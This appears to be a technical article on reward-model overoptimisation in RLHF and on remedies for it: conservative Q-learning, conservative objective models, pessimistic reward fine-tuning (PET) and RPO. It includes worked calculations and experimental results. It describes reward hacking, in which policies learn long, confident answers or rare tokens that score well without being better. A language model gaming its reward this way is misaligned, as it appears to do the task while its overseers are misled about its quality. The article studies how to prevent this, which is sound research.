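# Smooth and Conservative Reward Models: Keeping Unusual Responses from Receiving Inflated Scores

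## How reward models come to overrate unusual responses

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt by how much people would prefer it. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judges, either to train a model by reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several responses. The reward model is trained on a limited set of human or AI preferences, and its scores are least reliable for responses unlike any in that set. Training and selection both favor high scores, so they tend to favor these unusual responses. Smooth and conservative reward models are attempts to prevent this. A smooth reward model is constrained to give similar responses similar scores, and a conservative one keeps scores low where the preference data don't support high ones.

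This failure is usually called overoptimisation, or reward hacking. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a typical run, in which the training reward keeps climbing while performance on real tasks peaks and then declines. The policy (the language model being trained) may drift into long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, or repeat rare tokens (word fragments) that trigger a flaw in the reward model.

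### From preference pairs to a policy

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example prompts and answers to produce the supervised model. They then sample two responses to each prompt from that model, ask an annotator which is better, and train the reward model on the labeled pairs. Finally, they train the supervised model further to earn higher scores from the reward model.

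In that last step, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm computes the advantage, which is the difference between that score and the policy's average score on the prompt. Each update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates the average with a second learned function and limits how far one update can move the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and estimates the advantage from their scores.

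Best-of-N sampling needs no policy training at all. The developer draws N responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest score.

### What the comparisons leave open

Reward models usually learn through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_0$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

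A one-point lead in reward corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead to an 88% chance. The training loss is the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding a constant $C(x)$ to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so scores of 3 and 2 fit a comparison exactly as well as 103 and 102. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) remove this ambiguity with a small extra penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

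The same cancellation also means that the comparisons may not determine how all the responses to a prompt rank against each other. Suppose that for some prompt the annotators compared only A with B and C with D. Adding five points to the scores of both A and B leaves the loss unchanged, but it may move A from below C to far above it. A fifth response, E, which nobody compared with anything, doesn't appear in the loss. The network still gives E a score, often a sensible one, because it shares parameters across responses. But that score depends on how the network generalises, and no comparison tests whether it is right.

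Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models trained on the same preferences can disagree. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy on a benchmark of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Each model also scored the responses it picked much higher than models with a different pretraining seed did, and this gap remained in larger models. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, most of all when training let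 the policy move far from its starting point.

### Why selection finds the errors

A wrong score does no harm if the policy never produces the response, but optimisation makes wrong scores matter. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions. If every bidder estimates the value of an item with some error, the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it. The highest of N scores is likewise more inflated than a randomly chosen one.

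A small calculation shows how this can favour bad responses. Suppose familiar responses have a true quality of 0, and the reward model scores them with a random error of standard deviation 0.5. Unfamiliar responses have a true quality of −1, and their scores have an error of standard deviation 2. The errors average zero in both groups, so the reward model's average score for each group is correct. Now suppose we draw 16 responses from each group and take the highest score in each. The expected maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.77, so the expected highest score is $0 + 0.5 \times 1.77 \approx 0.9$ for the familiar group and $-1 + 2 \times 1.77 \approx 2.5$ for the unfamiliar one.

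| Draws from each group | Expected best familiar score | Expected best unfamiliar score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 2.53 |

With one or two draws from each group, the familiar responses, which are better, come out ahead. From about three draws on, the unfamiliar ones do, and with 16 draws the selected response has a score of 2.5 despite a quality of −1. Even four unfamiliar responses are enough to beat sixteen familiar ones on average. This happens because the scoring errors are more spread out for unfamiliar responses. If both groups had an error of 0.5, the best of 16 unfamiliar responses would score about −0.1 and lose.

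The turn from gain to loss is a general pattern for selection rules of this kind. Khalaf and colleagues proved that for best-of-N and some closely related methods, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses exactly once. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but that name overstates the result, because the theorem also allows true reward to improve steadily. It does imply that once true reward has peaked and begun to fall, stronger selection will not raise it again.

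### The gold-reward experiments

Tracing such a curve with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

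They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the final policy and the initial one. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of a response, averaged over the responses the new policy writes. For best-of-N it follows from N alone, as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 at N = 16. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, and gold scores shifted so that the initial policy earns zero on average, the fitted curves were

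$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The first coefficient governs the early gain and the second how quickly it erodes. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak of the best-of-N curve at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and that of the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$; past those points the proxy score goes on rising and the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula on data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at N = 60,000, so the agreement there was a real prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the origin and so cannot be right for very small $d$.

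Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so their gold scores began to fall later in optimisation. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at nearly the same divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimise faster.

Gao and colleagues' explanation of the decline fits the calculation with the two groups. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise of constant size, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then a response with a positive proxy score $s$ has an expected gold reward of $s \cdot \mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$. This is less than $s$ but still rises with it, so this kind of noise cannot make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to out-of-distribution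 failure. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may extend the rule to lengths at which it no longer holds, and the policy will learn to write answers of those lengths.

As the paper acknowledges, the experiment doesn't measure any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want. The models are also several generations old. Still, the shape of the curves has held up better than one might expect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

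Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence the developer allows. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, although $\log M$ alone did almost as well for the smallest proxy. If the rule is right, more data helps slowly, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

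### Low error and high regret

Before policy training, a developer can check the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. Those pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so the check measures average accuracy on responses that the policy may soon stop producing. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) state that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best available policy.

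An example in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), which concerns learned models of an environment rather than reward models, shows how much a planner can lose from an error that would rarely appear in data. The planner must choose a string of $L$ binary digits. The learned model predicts the payoff correctly for every string except the all-zeros string, which it overrates. The planner chooses that string and loses 1/4. If data were drawn evenly from all strings, the error would affect only one observation in $2^L$, about one in a million for $L = 20$, but the planner would still lose 1/4.

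In that example, more data of the same kind would eventually help, because enough observations would include the one bad string. Ackermann and colleagues show that in RLHF even unlimited data may not be enough. With endless pairs from the supervised model, training finds the parameters that fit those pairs best. Once the policy has changed, other parameters would fit its responses better, and a policy that is optimal under the original parameters can do worse than one that is optimal under the better-fitting ones. The argument assumes that the network cannot represent human preferences exactly and so must trade accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others, which seems safe to assume of any real network. Their remedy reweights the old pairs as the policy changes.

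### The KL penalty and its blind spot

The standard safeguard is to charge the policy for moving. Instead of the score alone, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference, normally the supervised model, and $\lambda$ the price. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the charge, in economic terms, as an adjustment cost for leaving the baseline. The reasoning behind it is that the reward model learned from responses like those of the reference and should be accurate near them.

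The weakness is visible in the solution. The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

If the reference model gives a response once in a thousand tries and the reward model scores it 3.5 points above all the others, the new policy gives that response about 3% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and about 52% of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$. The penalty holds back an excellent unusual answer exactly as much as a worthless one with the same score and the same probability under the reference model. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the penalty does not address errors in the reward model, and that a developer wants the policy to move away from the reference model wherever the improvement is certain.

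Gao and colleagues found that the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. The effect resembled stopping training early. They warn that the finding could be sensitive to their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when scores under the reference model are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a level $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Suppose the reference model produces responses scoring above $t$ with probability $p$, and a policy raises that probability to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. These responses have an average score above $t$, so the policy's mean score rises by roughly $c$ or more. The divergence is about $c/t$ times $\log(1/p)$, and under a heavy tail that logarithm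 grows more slowly than $t$. As $t$ increases, the penalty therefore approaches zero while the gain remains, and $c$ can be arbitrarily large. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy can get a very high proxy reward while being no better than the model it started from.

The same paper proves that if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores under one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have had a divergence of more than 13, but its mean score would have risen by only about 0.02. These results make failure from heavy-tailed errors seem less likely, but Gao and colleagues had still seen gold scores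 fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors and quality are not independent, so the features that push a score too high also make the response worse. A penalty on distance cannot distinguish these features from good ones.

### Smoothness and conservatism

If the penalty is the same for accurate and inaccurate scores, the remaining option is to change the scores. Smoothness and conservatism are two properties that often appear together but have different effects.

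Smoothness limits how fast a score can change. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $L$ for which

$$|r(x,y) - r(x,y')| \le L \cdot \mathrm{dist}(y,y')$$

holds for every pair of responses, given some way of measuring the distance between them. Suppose the score of a familiar response $y_0$ is wrong by at most $e$, and true quality is itself smooth with constant $L^*$. Then the score of a response at distance $D$ from $y_0$ can be wrong by at most $e + (L + L^*)D$. Close to the data this rules out sudden spikes, which are what an optimiser would otherwise find. Far from the data the bound becomes too loose to matter. The assumption about true quality can also fail, since changing one digit may turn a correct solution into a wrong one.

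A smooth function can still be badly wrong in a consistent direction. A reward model that adds a hundredth of a point for every extra word is very smooth, yet it will score a ten-thousand-word answer above any short one. Conservatism addresses this by limiting how high a score can go without evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues call a score conservative if it drops when several reward models disagree about a response, and other methods use other signs of missing evidence. A conservative score need not be smooth, since it could drop abruptly at the edge of the data.

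In the calculation with 16 draws, either remedy could make the familiar group win again. Smoothness, where it works, reduces the spread of errors among unfamiliar responses, which would have to fall from 2 to a little over 1. Conservatism lowers the scores of all unfamiliar responses without changing the spread, and the deduction would have to be about 1.7 points.

In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the ideal proxy scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, and a response that appears in no comparison gets the average score. Any policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so overoptimisation cannot occur. This would be enough if reward models could compute that expectation, but the evidence from the 25 T5 models suggests that they are far from doing so. Pessimistic methods deliberately score responses below the best estimate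 to guard against errors in that estimate. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that supports this approach. It shows that a policy trained on the ordinary best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant responses well enough.

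## Training the reward model to score the optimiser's favourites lower

One way to build a pessimistic reward model is to use an optimiser during training to search for the responses the model scores highest, and train the model to score them lower. Another term in the loss keeps the model consistent with the preference data. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which responses the model overrates, because the optimiser's search can find them. Researchers first developed this method for simulated robots and engineering designs, and the versions for language models have the same structure.

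### Conservative Q-learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones. Many algorithms train a Q-function, which predicts the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation. Because the record has no outcomes for untried actions, the Q-function can overrate them. The agent then learns to favour those actions, just as an optimiser favours responses that a reward model overrates.

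Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\text{prediction error})^2\big].$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ an action, and $\mu$ a distribution that favours actions with high Q-values, such as the current policy. The penalty lowers the values of those actions and raises the values of the recorded ones. Its effect is easiest to see when there is only one decision to make. If $r(a)$ is the average recorded reward of an action and $p(a)$ is its share of the record, the loss is smallest at

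$$Q(a) = r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{p(a)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and there are two actions. The first makes up 10% of the record, but the policy takes it half the time, which is 5 times as often. Its value is therefore 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2 points below its recorded average. The second makes up the other 90% of the record and the other half of the policy's choices, and its value is 0.22 points above its recorded average. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate is 0.89 points too low.

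This average is never too high in the one-decision case, and Kumar and colleagues prove the same for sequences of decisions when $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error. The value of a single common action can still be too high, as the second action shows. Dropping the mean over the data would make every value a lower bound, but a looser one than necessary, since training uses only the policy's average. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the prediction error to an anchor that holds the values of familiar actions in place while the penalty pushes down the values of unfamiliar ones.

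Conservative Q-learning often reached two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods. Its weakness is that the penalty formula depends on how rare an action is in the record, whether or not the action is good. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random recordings of two simulated walking robots and found that performance fell as the random share rose. The expert's actions are rare in such a mixture, so a policy that copies them receives a large penalty.

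### Conservative objective models

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applied the same penalty to design problems, which are closer to the reward-model setting because they involve no sequence of decisions. An engineer has a table of past designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, with a measured score $y$ for each, and wants a better design without making new measurements. The usual approach trains a network $\hat f$ to predict the score of a design $x$, then uses gradient ascent to repeatedly change $x$ in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest. Most possible inputs are not workable designs, so the ascent easily ends at a useless input with a high predicted score.

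A conservative objective model (COM) minimises

$$\alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[\hat f(x)]\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat f(x) - y)^2\big].$$

The last term is ordinary regression error. The optimiser generates the inputs in $\mu$. At each training step, the algorithm takes a design from the table, runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current $\hat f$, and uses the result. As the network changes, the ascent reaches different inputs, and the penalty then applies to those.

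The second mean prevents a general drop in scores. Without it, the network could reduce the penalty by lowering every prediction, including those for designs it already predicts accurately. If it could only shift all its predictions by the same amount, it would lower each by exactly $\alpha$, because any further reduction would add more regression error than it saved in penalty. With both means in the loss, a uniform shift cancels out of the penalty, so the network can reduce the penalty only by lowering its predictions for the climbed designs relative to those for the recorded ones.

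After training, the algorithm starts from the best recorded design and again climbs for 50 steps. Trabucco and colleagues use the same number of steps as in training so that the final search stays in the region where training has already lowered the inflated scores.

A good value of $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the scores, and without new measurements there is no safe way to tune it. The practical version therefore replaces it with a threshold $\tau$:

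$$\text{minimise the regression error subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[\hat f(x)] \le \tau.$$

During training, the algorithm raises $\alpha$ while the gap exceeds $\tau$ and lowers $\alpha$ otherwise. The scores are first rescaled to a standard deviation of one, so a $\tau$ of 0.5, the value for all continuous tasks, allows the network to rate the climbed designs on average at most half a standard deviation above the recorded ones. For discrete tasks, such as DNA sequences, $\tau$ was 2. In two tests of $\tau$, a higher value made the optimisation steadier, which is surprising because a higher threshold allows a larger gap and so less conservatism.

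Trabucco and colleagues prove that, for large enough $\alpha$, the average predicted score of the designs the optimiser finds is no higher than their average true score. In their argument, each training update lowers an input's score by an amount proportional to $\alpha$ times how much more similar the input is to the climbed designs than to the recorded ones. Two inputs are similar here if the same change in the network's parameters moves both their scores. An input that resembles the climbed designs more than the recorded ones therefore gets a lower score, even if the ascent never visited it.

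The proof assumes some random noise in the ascent and a very wide network, for which this description of training is accurate. It also assumes that the true score is smooth and that the learned function may have a considerably larger Lipschitz constant. A conservative model's scores must be able to fall faster than the true score as designs move away from the data, so a strict smoothness constraint could work against the penalty. The guarantee holds only on average, so individual designs may still receive inflated scores. Setting $\tau$ also does not ensure that $\alpha$ becomes as large as the theorem requires.

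The experiments covered seven tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs and was judged by the true score of its best one. COMs and model inversion networks (MINs), which generate designs from a desired score, each came within one standard deviation of the top score on four tasks, but COMs had a much higher average across the tasks.

| Method | Normalised average, best of 128 designs | Normalised average, median design |
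|---|---|---|
| COMs | 0.985 | 0.590 |
| Gradient ascent on the mean of an ensemble | 0.852 | 0.528 |
| Gradient ascent on one network | 0.750 | 0.464 |
| MINs | 0.745 | 0.574 |

The lead is large for the best design and small for the median one. Plain gradient ascent did worst on tasks where the optimiser could go furthest wrong. When designing the shape of a four-legged robot, it scored 0.293, below the 0.565 of the best design in the table. On short DNA sequences that bind to a protein, it scored 0.977 against 0.945 for COMs, so conservatism brought no benefit there. Plain ascent's scores also tended to peak and then decline with more steps, as in overoptimisation, while COMs' scores stayed level. For three of the seven tasks, a trained model supplied the "true" scores, much like the gold reward model in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

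### Pessimistic fine-tuning of a reward model

A language model's response is a string of discrete tokens, which makes gradient ascent on it awkward. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use best-of-N sampling as the optimiser instead. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it by repeating three steps on batches of prompts:

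1. Draw 64 responses to each prompt from the supervised model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Draw one response to the same prompt from a reference policy.
3. Update the reward model to lower the first score relative to the second, while keeping the Bradley-Terry loss on the human comparisons low.

The reference policy is the same supervised model at a lower sampling temperature, which makes it stick to its most probable answers. In symbols, the fine-tuning minimises

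$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y_{\text{top}})] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y_{\text{ref}})] + \beta\,L(r),$$

where $L$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and a larger $\beta$ means less pessimism. Each part has a counterpart in a COM: best-of-64 replaces the gradient ascent, the reference responses replace the recorded designs, and the comparisons replace the measured scores. The reference term is even more necessary here, because the Bradley-Terry loss ignores uniform shifts and the reward model could otherwise lower the objective for ever by lowering every score.

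Xu and colleagues derive this objective from a minimax problem. One player picks the policy with the largest score advantage over the reference policy, and the other picks the reward model that makes this advantage as small as possible without fitting the comparisons badly. Training two networks against each other is often unstable, because the policy has to keep adapting to a changing reward model. Best-of-64 avoids this problem because taking the highest-scoring of 64 responses is always the best way to choose among them under a given reward model. The first player's best move is therefore always available without training.

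PET lowers the scores of the top-scored responses only as far as the comparisons allow, without labelling those responses as bad. Another approach turns such responses into labelled training pairs, which also makes reward models harder to exploit, according to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026).

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A beats B in 80% of comparisons, and nobody has compared C with anything. The reference policy writes A and B equally often and never writes C, but the sampling in step 1 is wide enough to produce all three. Let $L$ be the mean loss per comparison. (Xu and colleagues define it as a sum, but their algorithm and theorem fit the mean.)

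An ordinary reward model learns a gap $g$ between the scores of A and B such that $\sigma(g) = 0.8$, which gives $g = 1.39$. It might score A at 1.39 and B at 0, and happen to generalise in a way that scores C at 3. Best-of-N would then select C.

PET's first updates lower C and raise A and B by equal amounts. The gap between A and B doesn't change, so the fit to the comparisons doesn't suffer, and nothing resists the change until C has come down to the level of A. From then on A has the top score as well. Its advantage over the average reference response is $g/2$, and the objective becomes

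$$\frac{g}{2} + \beta\,\big[-0.8\log\sigma(g) - 0.2\log\sigma(-g)\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma(g) = 0.8 - \frac{1}{2\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 10$, the value Xu and colleagues used, the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.10, which lowers the implied probability that A beats B from 80% to 75%. At $\beta = 2$ the gap is only 0.20, and at $\beta = 5/3$ or below it disappears, so too much pessimism removes a preference that the data clearly support.

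Training lowers C's score only until it no longer exceeds A's, because lowering it further doesn't change the objective. PET never learns how good C is. Lowering the score prevents a bad choice if C is nonsense, but it also keeps the policy from choosing C if C is the best of the three answers.

### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Xu and colleagues prove that PET's policy does nearly as well as any best-of-N policy that the data cover. Their proof adapts one by Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. Both papers measure coverage by asking how badly a reward model can underrate a policy if it is accurate on the compared pairs. Write $\Delta^*(y,y')$ for the true difference in quality between two responses and $\Delta_r(y,y')$ for the difference under a reward model $r$. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, the coverage coefficient of a policy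 $\pi$ is

$$\kappa(\pi) = \sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\text{ref}}\big[\Delta^*(y,y') - \Delta_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\Delta^* - \Delta_r)^2\big]}},$$

or zero if this is negative. In the example, the policy that always writes A has a coefficient of 1/2, because an error in the gap between A and B shifts A's advantage over the reference by half as much. The policy that always writes C has an infinite coefficient, since a reward model can fit every comparison perfectly and still place C arbitrarily far below its true value within the allowed range.

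The theorem assumes that all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, that the true reward is one of the functions the network can represent, and that the $N$ comparisons are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model. With a suitable $\beta$, which grows with $\sqrt N$, the true quality $V$ of PET's policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{(1+e^{R})^2\,(\kappa(\pi)^2+1)\,\sqrt{6\log(M/\delta)}}{4\sqrt N}$$

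with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $M$ is the number of reward models needed to approximate every function in the class.

The reasoning splits the loss in quality into three parts. The first is how much the pessimistic reward underrates the rival policy $\pi$. Coverage limits this part. The second is how much better $\pi$ scores than $\hat\pi$ under the pessimistic reward, which can't be positive because $\hat\pi$ has the top score. The third is how much the pessimistic reward overrates $\hat\pi$. The training objective limits this part, since a reward model that fitted the comparisons equally well but gave $\hat\pi$ a lower score would have done better on that objective. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy, not all the bad ones an optimiser might find.

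The bound's numerical value is of little use. With scores between −5 and 5 and 100,000 comparisons, the factors in $R$ and $N$ alone come to about 17.6, although no two policies can differ by more than 10. Xu and colleagues set $1/\beta$ to 0.1, in line with earlier work, rather than taking $\beta$ from the theorem.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the final reward model is the one most pessimistic about the final policy. This is true of a minimax solution only if the result is the same whichever player moves first. Liu and colleagues prove that the order doesn't matter in their version, where a KL penalty leaves exactly one best policy for each reward model, but PET has no such penalty. In the example, C can tie with A, and a tie-break could then select C no matter how often annotators had compared A with B.

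### PET in experiments

Xu and colleagues tested PET on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They used Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, for the policies and reward models, and a larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, to judge whether each generated summary was better than the human one. They trained policies with PPO on both kinds of reward model, with and without a KL penalty.

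| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward led to a collapse that PET prevented. But developers normally use the penalty, and PET scored 0.6 points higher than that standard method. Averaged over two random seeds, the difference was 0.9 points (41.4% against 40.5%). The judge favoured PET more clearly in direct comparisons, preferring its summaries to the standard method's 57% of the time. PET won 51% of direct comparisons against Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference data without a separate reward model.

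The unpenalised PET policy is still informative, because it moved about twelve times as far from the reference as the standard run did and kept its quality. PPO took it to a divergence of 114, while the best-of-64 search used in fine-tuning corresponds to only about 3.2. So the lowered scores must have carried over to many responses that the 64 draws would almost never include. The coverage theorem does not explain this, since it applies only to best-of-N policies. Adding the KL penalty to PET made the result worse, which suggests that the two safeguards together were too cautious.

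With best-of-N sampling in place of PPO, PET raised the win rate on the summaries from the ordinary reward model's 28.4% to 38.2% at N = 16, and from 34.2% to 36.8% at N = 128. The ordinary model's win rate was still rising at N = 128, with no sign of overoptimisation, so PET's advantage in this test can't come from preventing a decline. That advantage was also smallest at N = 128, where selection was strongest.

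The second task was to continue film reviews from the IMDB website in a positive tone. A classifier labelled the comparisons and also supplied the true reward, so the policies could be scored directly, without a judge. PET scored 98.3, DPO 95.0, and PPO with an ordinary reward and a KL penalty 91.8. Averaged over two seeds, PET's score fell to 96.1, with a standard error of 2.2. This implies that the second run scored about 93.9, which is below DPO's score.

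### The same idea without a separate reward model

The minimax problem can also shape the training of a policy directly. DPO starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Any policy thus has an implicit reward, and in a comparison of two responses the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on the comparisons:

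$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Liu and colleagues illustrate the danger with three responses and a single comparison, in which A beats B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever B has probability zero, however the probability is divided between A and C. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time therefore fits the data perfectly, even if C is the worst of the three. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove more generally that if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy is flexible enough, the minimisers of DPO's loss include policies that give almost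 all their probability to responses outside the data and almost none to the preferred ones. Changing $\lambda$ affects how fast training approaches such a policy but doesn't rule it out.

Liu and colleagues start from a minimax problem like PET's, with a KL penalty added:

$$\max_\pi \min_r\; \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + L(r).$$

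The weight $\eta$ does the work of PET's $1/\beta$, and the baseline can be any policy whose responses the data cover. If the class of reward models is regular enough (a convex one, for instance), the maximum and the minimum can change places. For a fixed reward, the best policy then earns a penalised score of $\lambda\log Z(x)$. A baseline response $y_0$ has the implicit reward given above, which also contains $\lambda\log Z(x)$. Subtracting one from the other cancels this term and leaves $-\lambda\log\pi(y_0\mid x)$, plus a part that doesn't depend on the policy. The whole problem reduces to

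$$L_{\text{RPO}}(\pi) = \eta\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\text{base}}\big[-\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big] + L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi).$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline responses. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. In their three-response example, the extra term is smallest when A has probability one, which leaves C with probability zero and would do so even if C were the best response. Some developers had already added a supervised loss to DPO as a practical fix, and the derivation shows that this amounts to pessimism about the reward.

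In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models, the probability of the preferred responses stayed notably higher under RPO than under DPO. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. The standard error is about four points with 150 prompts per model, so neither result is far from an even split. RPO also scored higher on two chat benchmarks, by 0.1 and 0.2 points on the ten-point MT-Bench and by 2.1 and 0.2 percentage points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0. In tests by Xu and colleagues, however, DPO did better, winning 37.5% of comparisons with human summaries while RPO won 33.6%.

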